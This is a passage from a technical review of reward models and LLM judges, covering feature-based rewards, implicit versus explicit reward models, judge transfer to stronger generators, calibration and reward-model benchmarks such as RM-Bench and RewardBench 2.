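Go and colleagues compared their 14 features with a fully trained reward model, using 20,000 comparisons each from hh-rlhf and SHP, Stanford's set of Reddit replies. They used Flan-T5-XL and GPT-3.5 to score the features, and Flan-T5-XL was also the network they fully trained.

To test for memorisation, they split the training data into two halves of 10,000 pairs and trained a reward model on each. They sampled up to 256 responses per prompt, picked the one the first model scored highest, and measured how much the second model's score for it differed from the first's. If the two models had learned only general rules, their scores should have been similar. The fully trained models' scores diverged as the number of samples grew, while the scores from models with 14 features stayed close. The 14-feature models gave consistent scores after training on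 only about 500 pairs.

In another test, Go and colleagues used an existing reward model in place of human judgement to label the training pairs. They measured whether the new reward models' average scores rose and fell with the existing model's as the number of responses to choose from increased. Finally, they had Claude 2 compare the best of 16 responses with a randomly chosen one.

| | 14 features, GPT-3.5 | 14 features, Flan-T5-XL | Fully trained |
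|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the labelling model, hh-rlhf | 0.997 | 0.926 | 0.665 |
| Rank correlation with the labelling model, SHP | 0.981 | 0.928 | 0.057 |
| Win rate, hh-rlhf | 81.0% | 74.2% | 58.8% |
| Win rate, SHP | 67.2% | 58.0% | 56.4% |

The win rates for Flan-T5-XL and the fully trained model have standard errors of 3 to 5 points, so the two are indistinguishable on SHP. The GPT-3.5 figures come from a single trial with at most 16 responses per prompt.

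Flan-T5-Large wrote the responses in these tests, whereas Anthropic's models and Reddit users wrote the training responses. The reward models with small feature sets therefore did better on responses from a model they were not trained on. But without a comparable test on responses from the original sources, it is unclear whether they transferred better or were better reward models in general.

The number of features was probably not the main reason for their success. When Go and colleagues varied it on hh-rlhf, the win rate was 70.7% with one feature, 75.4% with six and 74.2% with all 14, differences within the margin of error. The single feature was Flan-T5-XL's helpfulness score, which depends very little on the preference data, but it still beat the fully trained model by 12 points. The benefit came mostly from what the scoring model had already learned about helpful answers.

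More data also changed the result. A fully trained OpenAssistant reward model, which had learned from a larger dataset, had a win rate of 82.9% on hh-rlhf. The win rates may overstate how well the small feature sets did, because Claude 2 was prompted to rate helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, all of which were on the list of features.

Naming the features did not make their weights easy to interpret, either. On hh-rlhf, readability had a weight of 0.184 when GPT-3.5 did the marking and −0.120 when Flan-T5-XL did. Most of the features were positively correlated with one another, so a regression can shift weight between them without changing its predictions much.

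*Dataset Featurization* (2025) replaced the handwritten list with features that a program found in the text without using preference labels. These did about as well as Go and colleagues' features when the two sets were the same size, and better when the new set was larger.

Movva and colleagues compared three levels of capacity on the same data: 32 sparse features, an embedding, and a fully trained Llama-3.2-3B reward model. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. Averaged over datasets, the sparse features scored 0.672 and the reward model scored 0.766. The sparse features achieved 84% of the embedding's improvement over guessing, so the embedding scored roughly 0.70. Adding more sparse features made them more redundant and improved prediction very little, and a fully trained 8-billion-parameter model did about as well as the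 3-billion-parameter one.

A few dozen features therefore capture most of what a linear score on the embedding can use, but training the whole network adds something more. The network could be getting better at judging quality or, on PRISM, at recognising the 21 generators, since reward models there do use generator identity. Either would improve results on a test from the same dataset.

*Preference learning in shades of gray* kept the trained networks and added four named features: length, toxicity, signs of refusal, and the similarity between prompt and response. Ten language models trained on hh-rlhf text alone had AUCs below 0.74. With the four features, the best reached 0.84. The size of the gain is surprising, because a network that reads the whole response should already be able to detect length and refusals. If the gain holds up, it suggests that training does not always find a property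 that the network is able to represent. Adding features offers no protection against memorisation, since the network keeps every feature it had before.

These comparisons vary the feature set without separating seen from unseen generators. Researchers could do both with PRISM. They could train four models on responses from 16 of its 21 generators: a 14-feature score, a 32-feature score, a linear score on an embedding and a full network. They could then compare how much accuracy each model loses on the other five generators. If greater capacity makes a reward model depend more on its training generators, the drop in accuracy should grow from each model to the next.

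The choice of features can matter even when there are few of them. Wojtowicz and colleagues predicted people's choices better from named dimensions than from random projections of the same embedding, in experiments on moral dilemmas and films with about 450 people each. People rule out most differences between two options as reasons for a choice, but Bradley-Terry training alone does not. In the paper's example, nobody would think a student picked Brown University over Penn State because its name comes first alphabetically.

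### One network, two ways of scoring

An explicit reward model has only a few thousand more weights than an implicit one built on the same language model, so their capacity is nearly equal. Yet Razin and colleagues found that implicit reward models depend more on the particular tokens (words and word fragments) in a response when both kinds are trained on the same data with the same loss.

They explain this by working out how one training step on a preference pair changes the reward of some other response. To simplify the algebra, they keep the hidden representations fixed and train only the last layer. For an explicit reward model,

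change in reward = η g ⟨h_new, h_chosen − h_rejected⟩.

Here η is the step size, g is the probability the model assigned to the wrong choice, and each h is a hidden representation. The angle brackets mean multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the products. The new response's reward rises if its representation is more like the chosen response's than the rejected one's, whatever words it contains.

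In an implicit reward model, the reward comes from the probabilities of the tokens themselves. Suppose someone asks the model whether it agrees with a statement, and the training pair has "Yes" as the chosen answer and "No" as the rejected one. Before the training step, the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.4 and "No" 0.1. For one-token answers to the same question, Razin and colleagues' formula reduces to a simple rule. The change is 1 for the chosen token, −1 for the rejected one and 0 for any other, minus the difference between the two probabilities, which is 0.3. (The units depend on the step size and other constants.)

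| Answer | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" (chosen) | rises | +0.7 |
| "No" (rejected) | falls | −1.3 |
| "Sure" | rises | −0.3 |
| "Nope" | falls | −0.3 |

The explicit column is based on the assumption that the network represents "Sure" much like "Yes" and "Nope" much like "No". In the implicit column, the reward for "Sure" falls even though it means the same as the chosen answer. The training step raises the probability of "Yes", and since all the probabilities must add up to 1, the total probability of the other tokens must fall.

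The implicit rewards for "Sure" and "Nope" also change by the same amount at every step. Every response starts with an implicit reward of zero because the trained model begins as a copy of the reference model, so the rewards for these two answers remain equal throughout training.

The paper's theorem on unseen tokens assumes that the hidden representations are fixed and all responses are one token long. Under these assumptions, an implicit reward model trained by gradient descent has an accuracy of exactly 50% on pairs of tokens that were not in its training data. An explicit reward model can do better. After enough training, it correctly ranks every unseen pair that the widest-margin solution ranks correctly. This solution is the smallest set of weights that separates all the training pairs by at least one point. The number of unseen pairs it ranks correctly depends on how well the hidden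 representations capture meaning.

However, the theorem does not hold capacity constant. With the representations fixed, an explicit reward model trains one list of weights, while an implicit one trains a separate list for every token in the vocabulary. The implicit model therefore has a far larger feature set, but the extra weights are useless for new tokens because each list belongs to one token. The experiments better test whether something besides capacity matters, because Razin and colleagues trained the whole network for both kinds of model.

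In a small controlled test, the researchers wrote four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, and trained four language models to prefer agreement. The explicit and implicit reward models both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still 100% accurate, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time, much worse than guessing. With longer responses, the changes at different tokens no longer cancel out, and in this test they evidently led the implicit models to score paraphrased agreement below paraphrased disagreement.

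The larger experiments used six language models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The team trained both kinds of reward model from each one, on UltraFeedback or RewardMATH, a set of maths solutions. GPT-4.1 paraphrased the UltraFeedback test responses and translated them into French and Spanish.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
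| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, held out | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | RewardMATH, held out | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Maths from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Explicit reward models were more accurate than implicit ones on reworded chat responses, as the theory predicts. But rewording reduced their accuracy more, by 8.7 points compared with 4.4, because the implicit models were already far less accurate on the original wording. Razin and colleagues argue that an ordinary held-out test already involves a change of wording, since its responses resemble the training ones in meaning but use different words. Implicit models' accuracy fell much further in maths, from near-perfect to chance, when the solutions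 came from another benchmark, though a different benchmark may change more than the wording.

The team also tested other explanations, including that an implicit reward model has a harder job because it must learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. They trained implicit and explicit models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit model was 99.3% accurate on new examples and the explicit one 98.0%, even though the implicit model could not produce a single correct route.

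The gap also remained after giving explicit models the hidden representations from every point in the response, as implicit models have, and after removing the reference model from the implicit reward. Another design asks the language model whether a response is good and uses the probability of the answer "Yes" as the reward. This design behaved like an explicit reward model, which suggests that the problem comes from scoring the response's own tokens rather than from using probabilities.

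Sensitivity to tokens would lead us to expect explicit reward models to lose their advantage when the subject changes, but it does not explain why implicit models trained on chat were ten points better on maths and code. Razin and colleagues do not establish the reason for this reversal. The implicit models had no such advantage after training on maths, when both kinds were close to guessing on chat and code.

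## How well do learned preferences transfer to responses from other models?

To measure how well a judge or reward model handles an unseen generator, researchers need to change which model wrote the responses and keep the questions the same. Singh and colleagues did this for judges, using questions with known answers so that the right verdict didn't depend on taste.

### Weak and strong generators

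The questions came from DeepScaleR, a set of 40,000 olympiad-style maths problems, and MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,000 multiple-choice questions in 14 fields, including law and psychology. Nine generators answered each question 20 times. Their success rates fell into two groups, with no generator in between.

| | Weak generators | Strong generators |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B | Gemma-3-12B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B, Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral-Small-24B |
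| Correct answers, DeepScaleR | 17–26% | 42–50% |
| Correct answers, MMLU-Pro | 34–43% | 56–69% |

The strong models are mostly newer or larger, so moving from the weak group to the strong one resembles keeping a judge in use after better generators come out.

Each preference pair consists of one correct and one incorrect answer from the same generator. If a generator answered a question correctly all 20 times, or never, it supplied no pairs for that question. The team then kept only the questions that appeared in both groups' data, so a difference between the groups cannot be due to one having harder questions. Each training set had 70,000 pairs for DeepScaleR and 10,000 for MMLU-Pro, and each test set had 2,500 pairs.

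The team built judges from three language models, Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-Small-24B. Language models tend to judge their own answers poorly, so the team never used a judge's base model as a generator. They trained each judge on responses from either three weak generators or three strong ones. The generators came from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families for the two Mistral judges, and from the Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families for the Llama judge. Every unseen generator therefore belonged to the same family as a generator in the training data. A model from an unfamiliar developer could be harder to judge than these results suggest.

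GPT-4o wrote several explanations and verdicts for each pair, which served as training data. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trained a judge to imitate the outputs that reached the right verdict. DPO trained it to raise the probability of those outputs relative to the ones that reached the wrong verdict, and a third recipe combined the two losses with equal weight. Because DPO here trained the judge on written verdicts, the result is still a judge and not an implicit reward model.

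Judges often favour whichever response comes first, so Singh and colleagues showed every pair in both orders and counted it as correct only if the judge picked the right answer both times. Random guessing would score 25% on this measure, and always picking the first response would score zero. A score of 40% is therefore better than guessing for a judge, but it would be worse than guessing for a reward model, where guessing would score 50%.

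### Four comparisons from four accuracies

Write A(weak→strong) for the accuracy of a judge that trained on weak generators' responses and is tested on strong generators' responses. Two training sets and two test sets give four such accuracies. For Mistral-24B with the combined recipe, on DeepScaleR questions that were not in the training data, they were:

- A(weak→weak) = 71.4%
- A(weak→strong) = 65.2%
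- A(strong→weak) = 68.5%
- A(strong→strong) = 71.1%

The paper defines four metrics as differences between them.

| Metric | Formula | Mistral-24B, combined recipe |
|---|---|---|
| FutureProof | A(weak→strong) − A(weak→weak) | 65.2 − 71.4 = −6.2 |
| RefreshAdvantage | A(strong→strong) − A(weak→strong) | 71.1 − 65.2 = +5.9 |
| BackCompatibility | A(strong→weak) − A(weak→weak) | 68.5 − 71.4 = −2.9 |
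| CompatibilityShift | A(strong→weak) − A(strong→strong) | 68.5 − 71.1 = −2.6 |

FutureProof and CompatibilityShift compare the same judge on different test responses, while RefreshAdvantage and BackCompatibility compare different judges on the same test responses. A developer whose judge was trained on responses from last year's models would see the 6.2-point drop when judging new models' responses, and could gain 5.9 points by retraining the judge on those new responses.

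The same calculation for every judge on DeepScaleR gives the following, in percentage points.

| Judge and recipe | FutureProof | RefreshAdvantage | BackCompatibility | CompatibilityShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | −4.2 | +0.3 | −1.9 | +1.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DPO | −5.5 | +7.0 | +0.2 | −1.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, combined | −3.2 | +4.0 | −0.9 | −1.7 |
| Ministral-8B, SFT | −4.0 | +2.0 | −3.3 | −1.3 |
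| Ministral-8B, DPO | −1.6 | +4.3 | +0.7 | −2.0 |
| Ministral-8B, combined | −3.5 | +7.6 | +2.1 | −2.0 |
| Mistral-24B, SFT | −0.9 | +1.1 | −1.6 | −1.9 |
| Mistral-24B, DPO | −3.2 | +4.4 | −2.3 | −3.4 |
| Mistral-24B, combined | −6.2 | +5.9 | −2.9 | −2.6 |
| Average | −3.6 | +4.1 | −1.1 | −1.6 |

All nine weak-trained judges were less accurate on strong generators' responses. Retraining improved all nine, by 0.3 to 2.0 points with SFT and by 4.0 to 7.6 points with the other two recipes. The strong-trained judges were only slightly less accurate on weak generators' responses than judges trained on those responses. Singh and colleagues conclude that a retrained judge can replace the old one with little loss, which seems right on average, though Ministral-8B with SFT lost 3.3 points.

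Some of the paper's detailed claims do not match the accuracies it reports. By those accuracies, Mistral-24B gained 4.4 points from retraining with DPO, about the same as Ministral-8B and less than Llama-3.1-8B. The text gives the gain as 7.6 points, which is Ministral-8B's gain with the combined recipe, and takes this as a sign that larger judges gain more. Mistral-24B also lost 2.3 points in backward compatibility with DPO, although the abstract reports that DPO consistently improves it.

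With 2,500 pairs in each test set, the difference between two test sets has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the smallest drops in the table could be chance. The nine negative values are also weaker evidence of a real drop than nine independent ones would be, because the judges share test sets.

The changes were smaller on MMLU-Pro, for which the paper reports results only for the two Mistral judges. FutureProof ranged from −0.1 to −1.8, which is within sampling error for any single judge, while RefreshAdvantage ranged from +1.3 to +4.4. Singh and colleagues suggest that judging answers to knowledge questions depends less on which model wrote them than judging long mathematical reasoning does. The smaller training set may also have contributed, since the performance of judges that learn less from their training responses drops less when the responses change.

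### Are stronger models' mistakes harder to spot?

A weak model may get an olympiad problem wrong by misreading it, while a strong model may make one slip in an otherwise sound solution. FutureProof cannot distinguish the effect of the strong model's subtler errors from a failure of learned preferences to transfer.

The paper also reports each judge's accuracy before training. The table below averages results over recipes and judges for questions that were not in the training data.

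| Judge | DeepScaleR, weak responses | DeepScaleR, strong responses | MMLU-Pro, weak responses | MMLU-Pro, strong responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.1% | 31.6% | 32.3% | 31.0% |
| Trained on weak responses | 54.5% | 50.9% | 45.8% | 44.8% |
| Trained on strong responses | 53.4% | 55.0% | 46.5% | 47.5% |

Before training, the judges were 3.5 points less accurate on DeepScaleR's strong responses than on its weak ones. Training on weak responses raised accuracy by 19.4 points on weak responses and 19.3 points on strong ones. By this measure, almost all of the improvement carried over to strong responses, and the lower accuracy on them after training reflects the gap that existed beforehand rather than a failure of transfer.

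Judges trained on strong responses did even better on such responses, at 55.0%. Transfer should be measured against what this training achieved, and by that standard training on weak responses gave about 83% of the available improvement (19.3 points out of about 23). On MMLU-Pro the share was 84%. Transfer was poor in some cases. For Llama-3.1-8B with DPO, training on weak responses gave less than half the improvement that training on strong ones did.

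Strong models' mistakes are not harder for every judge. The strong-trained judges were on average 1.6 points more accurate on strong responses than on weak ones. Suppose strong responses are harder by d points, and being unfamiliar with a group of generators lowers a judge's accuracy by u points, whichever group it is. A weak-trained judge is then d + u points less accurate on strong responses than on weak ones, and a strong-trained judge is u − d points less accurate on weak responses than on strong ones. These differences were 3.6 and 1.6 points on DeepScaleR, so u is 2.6 and d is 1.0. On MMLU-Pro, the same calculation puts u at about 1.0 and d at about zero.

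The untrained judges' 3.5-point drop suggests a larger d than this. Subtle errors may mostly mislead judges that have not learned what to look for. If so, difficulty depends on the judge as well as the responses, and the two estimates need not agree. Scores close to the 25% expected from random guessing are also hard to compare with scores in the fifties.

RefreshAdvantage also needs a check, because the strong generators' responses might be better training material in general. If so, judges trained on them should also do better on weak responses. On DeepScaleR they did slightly worse, so the 4.1-point gain from retraining seems to come largely from matching the training responses to the test responses. On MMLU-Pro they did 0.7 points better on weak responses, so part of the 2.7-point gain there probably comes from better training material.

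### Further training instead of retraining

Retraining from scratch takes a lot of compute, so Singh and colleagues also tried training the weak-trained judges further on strong responses. They did this on DeepScaleR with DPO only. Each cell gives accuracy on weak responses, then on strong ones.

| Training responses | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B | Mistral-24B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak only | 39.4%, 33.9% | 56.4%, 54.9% | 68.6%, 65.4% |
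| Weak, then strong | 40.1%, 37.2% | 55.3%, 54.8% | 66.8%, 66.1% |
| Strong only | 39.6%, 40.9% | 57.2%, 59.2% | 66.3%, 69.7% |

The paper reports that continued training improved FutureProof for all three judges and nearly removed the advantage of retraining for Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B. The accuracies support only the first claim, and much of that improvement is an artefact. FutureProof is a gap between two accuracies, so it also improves when accuracy on weak responses falls. Ministral-8B improved only for this reason, since it lost 1.1 points on weak responses and gained nothing on strong ones. Mistral-24B lost 1.7 points on weak responses and gained 0.7 on strong ones. Only Llama-3.1-8B clearly benefited. Retraining kept its advantage, as judges trained on strong responses from the start were still about 4 points ahead on strong responses in all three cases.

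The comparison was uneven, since the continued judges made one pass through the strong responses and the others made three. Setting DPO's constant β to 1.0 also kept the continued judges fairly close to their starting point. With β at 0.1, which allows more change, the extra training made both Mistral judges less accurate on strong responses. A longer or better-tuned second stage might still work, but this experiment gives little reason to prefer it to retraining.

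### New questions cost as much as new generators

The paper's fifth metric, QuestionGen, is a judge's accuracy on unseen questions minus its accuracy on questions from its training data. In both cases, the responses are new and come from generators the judge was trained on.

On DeepScaleR, 17 of the 18 trained judges were less accurate on new questions, and the average loss across all 18 was 4.9 points. Mistral-24B had the largest losses, at 10.2 points with the combined recipe and strong responses. SFT usually produced the smallest losses, but SFT judges had also improved least. On MMLU-Pro the average loss was 2.8 points. The untrained judges' accuracy on DeepScaleR differed by only 0.3 points between the two sets of questions, so the new questions were not noticeably harder and the loss must come from training.

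Weak-trained judges averaged 59.1% accuracy on new responses from known generators to questions they had trained on. Their accuracy fell to 54.5% when the questions were also new, and to 50.9% when the generators were new as well. New questions therefore reduced accuracy slightly more than new generators did.

Some of what the judges learned about particular questions helped them judge any generator's answers. On strong generators' responses, weak-trained judges were 3.0 points more accurate for questions they had trained on than for new ones. They may have memorised the correct answers or learned something more general about the problems, such as where people tend to go wrong. The experiment does not separate these explanations, but neither kind of knowledge would help much with new questions.

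### What same-generator pairs leave out

Singh and colleagues prompted the judge to ignore style, length and formatting, but some variation in style remained within the same-generator pairs. They picked one of four prompts at random for each DeepScaleR response, and one of the prompts includes an instruction to use steps with headings on complex problems, so one response in a pair may have headings while the other doesn't. There is no obvious reason for headings to correlate with correctness.

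Drawing both responses from one generator makes the results easier to interpret, because the losses cannot come from an outdated learned ranking of generators. For the same reason, the experiment provides little evidence about how much harm a preference for a generator's style would do. As the earlier house-style example showed, a reward model that does well on pairs that share a style can still do badly on pairs that don't. It could therefore do much worse at comparing an old model with a new one, which is the comparison a developer choosing between them needs.

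The results also concern judges with facts to check. A judge can work through a maths problem before giving a verdict, and an error is equally wrong whichever model wrote it. A scalar reward model (one that gives each response a single score) reads the response once, and in open-ended chat it has to predict what people like, including tone and level of detail, which are the properties that differ most visibly between generators. I expect transfer to be worse in open-ended chat, but that is a guess based on the mechanism, and these experiments did not measure it.

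### Reward models moved between datasets

In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained scalar reward models on one preference dataset and tested them on open-ended responses from others of the same general kind. The helpfulness datasets were Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback, and the harmlessness datasets were Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL.

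They mainly wanted to know whether a small reward model can teach a larger one, a problem known as weak-to-strong generalisation. "Weak" here describes the teacher, not the models that generated the responses. They trained a teacher with 1 to 2 billion parameters on the original labels for half of a dataset. The teacher then estimated the probability that one response in each pair in the other half would be preferred, and they trained a student with 8 billion parameters to reproduce those probabilities.

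The paper measures transfer as the student's accuracy on another dataset minus the teacher's. A second measure, the Net Transfer Score, also subtracts any amount by which the student falls below the teacher on the dataset it trained on. In one case, a student beat its teacher by 8.06 points on Anthropic's helpfulness data but was 2.12 points worse on HelpSteer3, which both had trained on, so its net score was 5.94.

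A student can score positively on these measures even if its preferences transferred poorly, since a student with 8 billion parameters can beat a teacher with 1 billion on unfamiliar data while still losing a great deal of accuracy there. It is more informative to compare the student with a large reward model trained on original labels. Students trained in the standard way scored 1.0 point below this model on their own dataset and 6.4 points below it on other datasets. Le and colleagues attribute 1.15 points of the larger gap to the teacher's labels. This implies that moving between datasets lowers accuracy by about 5.2 points, even for a large model trained on original labels.

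New generators may cause this loss, but the paper acknowledges that prompts and annotators may also differ between datasets. The preferences of a reward model trained on HelpSteer3 might not match Anthropic's labels because the two groups of annotators wanted different things, and better transfer would not fix that.

### Keeping the features close to the original

Le and colleagues suspected that part of the loss arises because training pulls the network's hidden representations towards features specific to one dataset. Their remedy, Representation Anchoring, keeps a frozen copy of the language model from before preference training and penalises the student for moving away from it:

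loss = preference loss + λ × (D_A + D_B),

where D_A and D_B measure the distance for the two responses in the pair. For each response,

D = (1 / Td) × Σ ‖h_t − h_t,frozen‖²,

where T is the number of tokens in the response, h_t is the student's final-layer representation at token t, h_t,frozen is the frozen copy's, and d is the length of each representation. The sum runs over the response's tokens and leaves out the prompt. The penalty falls between the two extremes of a fixed embedding and a fully trained network. The network can still develop new features, but it pays for each departure from the old ones. The frozen copy adds about 14% to training time, and developers can discard it afterwards.

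Anchoring improved transfer in 18 of the 24 combinations of model family, training dataset and test dataset, made no difference in one and made transfer worse in five. It helped most with a Llama student trained on HelpSteer3, whose lead over its teacher rose from 1.5 to 8.2 points on Anthropic's helpfulness data and from 4.8 to 7.9 on UltraFeedback. A Qwen student trained on the same dataset was level with its teacher on Anthropic's helpfulness data without anchoring and 2.6 points behind with it.

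Overall, the average gap to the ceiling on other datasets fell from 6.4 to 5.5 points. So anchoring removed most of the loss that Le and colleagues attribute to the teacher's labels, but almost none of the loss from changing datasets. Drift in the representations may be one cause of poor transfer, but on this evidence it is not the main one.

Simpler restraints also helped. In the Llama and HelpSteer3 case, stopping training early gave leads of 3.8 and 6.3 points on the two other datasets, compared with 1.5 and 4.8 for ordinary training. This fits the finding that reward models trained on PRISM and Community predicted new users' choices best after a single pass through the data. A penalty on changes to the network's weights did better than anchoring did on UltraFeedback, at 9.0 points, but worse on Anthropic's data, at 4.2. Because the results vary so much between these two test sets, it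 is hard to say which restraint a developer should choose for a third.

### Does a reward model's confidence transfer?

A fall in accuracy does less harm if the reward model's confidence also falls. Developers could then ignore pairs with close scores or collect more human choices for them. This requires calibration, meaning that when the model ranks pairs with 80% confidence, it ranks about 80% of them correctly.

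The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Predictions are sorted into ten bins by confidence, and ECE is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by bin size. If a model averages 90% confidence on a bin of pairs and gets 75% of them right, the gap for that bin is 15 points.

LeVine and colleagues also measured calibration in their 2023 experiment, which tested a reward model for English summaries on machine translations. Calibration error was 14.5% on the English originals, 10.8% when only the prompts were translated, and 20.0% when only the responses were translated. The model was less accurate on the translated responses, but its confidence did not fall to match.

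They also replaced, inserted or deleted words at random, in gradually increasing amounts. With moderate damage to the responses, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model became overconfident. With heavy damage, confidence fell too, and calibration became better than on the original responses. Better calibration doesn't make the model useful, because a model that gives every pair a 50% chance and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which response is better. The overconfidence at moderate damage is more relevant to new chat models, since their responses are fluent text and nothing like random words.

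LeVine and colleagues also tried to detect unfamiliar responses from the two scores alone, using the quantity

−ln(e^r₁ + e^r₂),

which is high when both scores are low. It separated pairs with translated responses from the originals with an AUC of 0.73. One reason to distrust this in general is that the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so training does nothing to fix their level, on which the method relies.

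A more recent experiment gives a better result for a different kind of reward. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, describe a 26-billion-parameter model built by their company, FuturixAI. The model reads a maths problem and an answer and estimates the probability that the answer is correct. Like an explicit reward model, it computes this from the network's hidden representation.

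To calibrate it, they adjusted the raw probability p with two fitted numbers:

reward = σ(a × ln(p / (1 − p)) + b).

They fitted a and b on 1,024 labelled answers from four models: Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. This gave a = 1.04 and b = −0.56, so a raw probability of 0.80 became a reward of 0.71. They then froze both numbers and used the reward to train a fifth model, Qwen3-1.7B, by reinforcement learning. The calibration data included none of Qwen3-1.7B's answers, which kept changing during training.

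On 25,600 of these answers, the calibration error was 0.074, up from 0.048 on the answers used for fitting. For comparison, Agnihotri and Kapoor asked the same question of the language model their reward model was built on, took the probabilities it gave to the two answer options, and calibrated them in the same way. The error for this version more than doubled, from 0.062 to 0.141. The calibrated reward also stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy throughout training, and there was no sign that the policy was learning to write answers that the reward overrated.

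The policy's accuracy on a held-out maths test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, about the same as after training on the answer key. With the comparison reward, which was less well calibrated, it rose to 75.5%. The difference between the two rewards is within the noise, so the experiment does not show that better calibration produces a better policy. The experiment was a single run on maths only, and both the policy and the reward's base model belong to the Qwen family, which may have made the policy's answers easier to judge.

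Calibration carried over less well to harder problems. In a second run, on problems the policy mostly failed, the average reward was 0.28 but only 17% of the answers were correct. Much of this gap is probably due to the lower share of correct answers, which was 36% in the data used for fitting. If correct and incorrect answers otherwise look the same in both sets, evidence that justifies a probability of 50% when 36% of answers are correct justifies only 27% when 17% are. The first run fits the same explanation, because the policy there was right more often than the four generators, and the reward was slightly too low.

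A new generator with a familiar style can still upset calibration in this way if its answers are better or worse than those of the old generators. Recalibrating takes fairly little data when correct labels are available. On programming problems, the maths calibration left an error of 0.142, and refitting the two numbers on 100 labelled answers reduced it to 0.090.

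## Can a benchmark show how a reward model will behave on new responses?

A benchmark tests a reward model on a fixed set of responses, but a developer wants to know how the model will score responses that nobody has generated yet. How well the benchmark results predict those scores depends on how the test responses differ from each other. The earlier house-style example is useful for checking any test because we know that its reward gives 1.39 points for the house style and 1.10 for better content.

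### Which tests would the house-style reward pass?

| Test pairs | Reward that follows house style | Reward based on content only |
|---|---|---|
| Random held-out pairs from the training source | 80% | 75% |
| A held-out generator against a known one | Share of pairs in which people chose the house style | 75% |
| Same-generator pairs, both in one style | 75% | 75% |
| Better answer in plain prose, worse answer in the house style | 0% | 100% |
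| The same answer with and without the house style | Always prefers the house style | Tie |

The first three rows count agreement with people's choices, and the fourth counts how often the better answer wins.

As the earlier example showed, the fault can't be revealed by random held-out pairs or by pairs of same-style responses from one generator. Holding out a generator reveals it only if the new generator breaks the link between style and preference. If the new model also uses bold headings and people also prefer its answers, the faulty reward still does well on the test.

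Researchers can separate style from content by rewriting the responses. If they change only the style, they still need human votes, as with the counterfactual pairs described earlier. If they instead write the worse answer in the favoured style, they only need to know which answer is better.

Best-of-N selection tests a reward model on one generator's responses, so the same reward model can pass with one generator and fail with another. If the generator always writes plainly, the house-style reward chooses by content and the test doesn't reveal its preference for style. If the generator uses the house style in 5% of its responses, a sample of 16 contains at least one such response 56% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁶), and the reward then always picks one.

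### Altered responses

RM-Bench and reWordBench both alter the data of RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark for reward models. As Malik and colleagues describe them, RM-Bench varies the style and length of the responses, while reWordBench makes surface changes such as typos and paraphrases. Both check whether the reward model's judgements stay the same after the changes. RM-Bench more closely matches the fourth row of the table. reWordBench would not detect a reward for house style if the paraphrases kept the headings.

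An average score on a style test can also hide the fault. Suppose a test pairs a better and a worse answer in every combination of plain and house style. The house-style reward gets three of the four combinations right and fails only when the better answer is plain and the worse one is in house style. Its average is a respectable 75%, so the accuracy on that combination is the figure to look for.

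This may partly explain why scores on RM-Bench and the original RewardBench had a correlation of 0.98 across 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues trained. The models also varied widely in quality, and a few very weak models are enough to produce a high correlation between any two sensible benchmarks.

### RewardBench 2 and best-of-N selection

RewardBench 2 changes the prompts as well as the responses. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are real users' questions that had not appeared in other benchmarks. In five of its six domains, the reward model must pick the one correct response from four, so guessing scores 25%. The wrong responses differ from the correct one in content. Some contain planted factual errors, some answer a slightly different question, and some break an instruction such as "Answer without the letter u".

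The benchmark doesn't hold style constant, but a style preference causes more errors with its four candidates than it would with two. Suppose each response has an even chance of being in the house style, whether or not it is correct. The house-style reward would choose the correct response in 75% of pairs but only 56% of groups of four, because any of the three wrong answers could be chosen for its style.

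The sixth domain, Ties, contains questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow." A reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and keeps the differences among right answers small. This directly tests for arbitrary preferences, though the questions are much simpler than ordinary chat.

In the paper's results, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest average, 84.1%. It scored 98.4% at spotting off-topic answers and 66.3% on precise instructions. Leading reward models scored 20 points or more below their results on the original RewardBench. Scores on the two benchmarks also matched less closely for other developers' reward models than for the team's own. Malik and colleagues see this as a possible sign that developers had tuned their models to the older benchmark.

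RewardBench 2 tests whether its scores predict performance in use by applying 113 reward models to best-of-16 selection on seven sets of tasks, including maths, code and general chat. The models' average results had a correlation of 0.87 with their benchmark scores, which is strong evidence that the benchmark helps in choosing a reward model for this purpose. But Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote all the candidate responses, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same reward models would do best with another generator.

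### Human votes and checkable answers

In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, Frick, Li and colleagues tested reward models on two kinds of data. The first is 16,038 human votes from Chatbot Arena, comparing responses from 20 language models. The second is 2,555 questions whose answers a program can check, with 32 sampled responses to each. Four language models supplied those responses.

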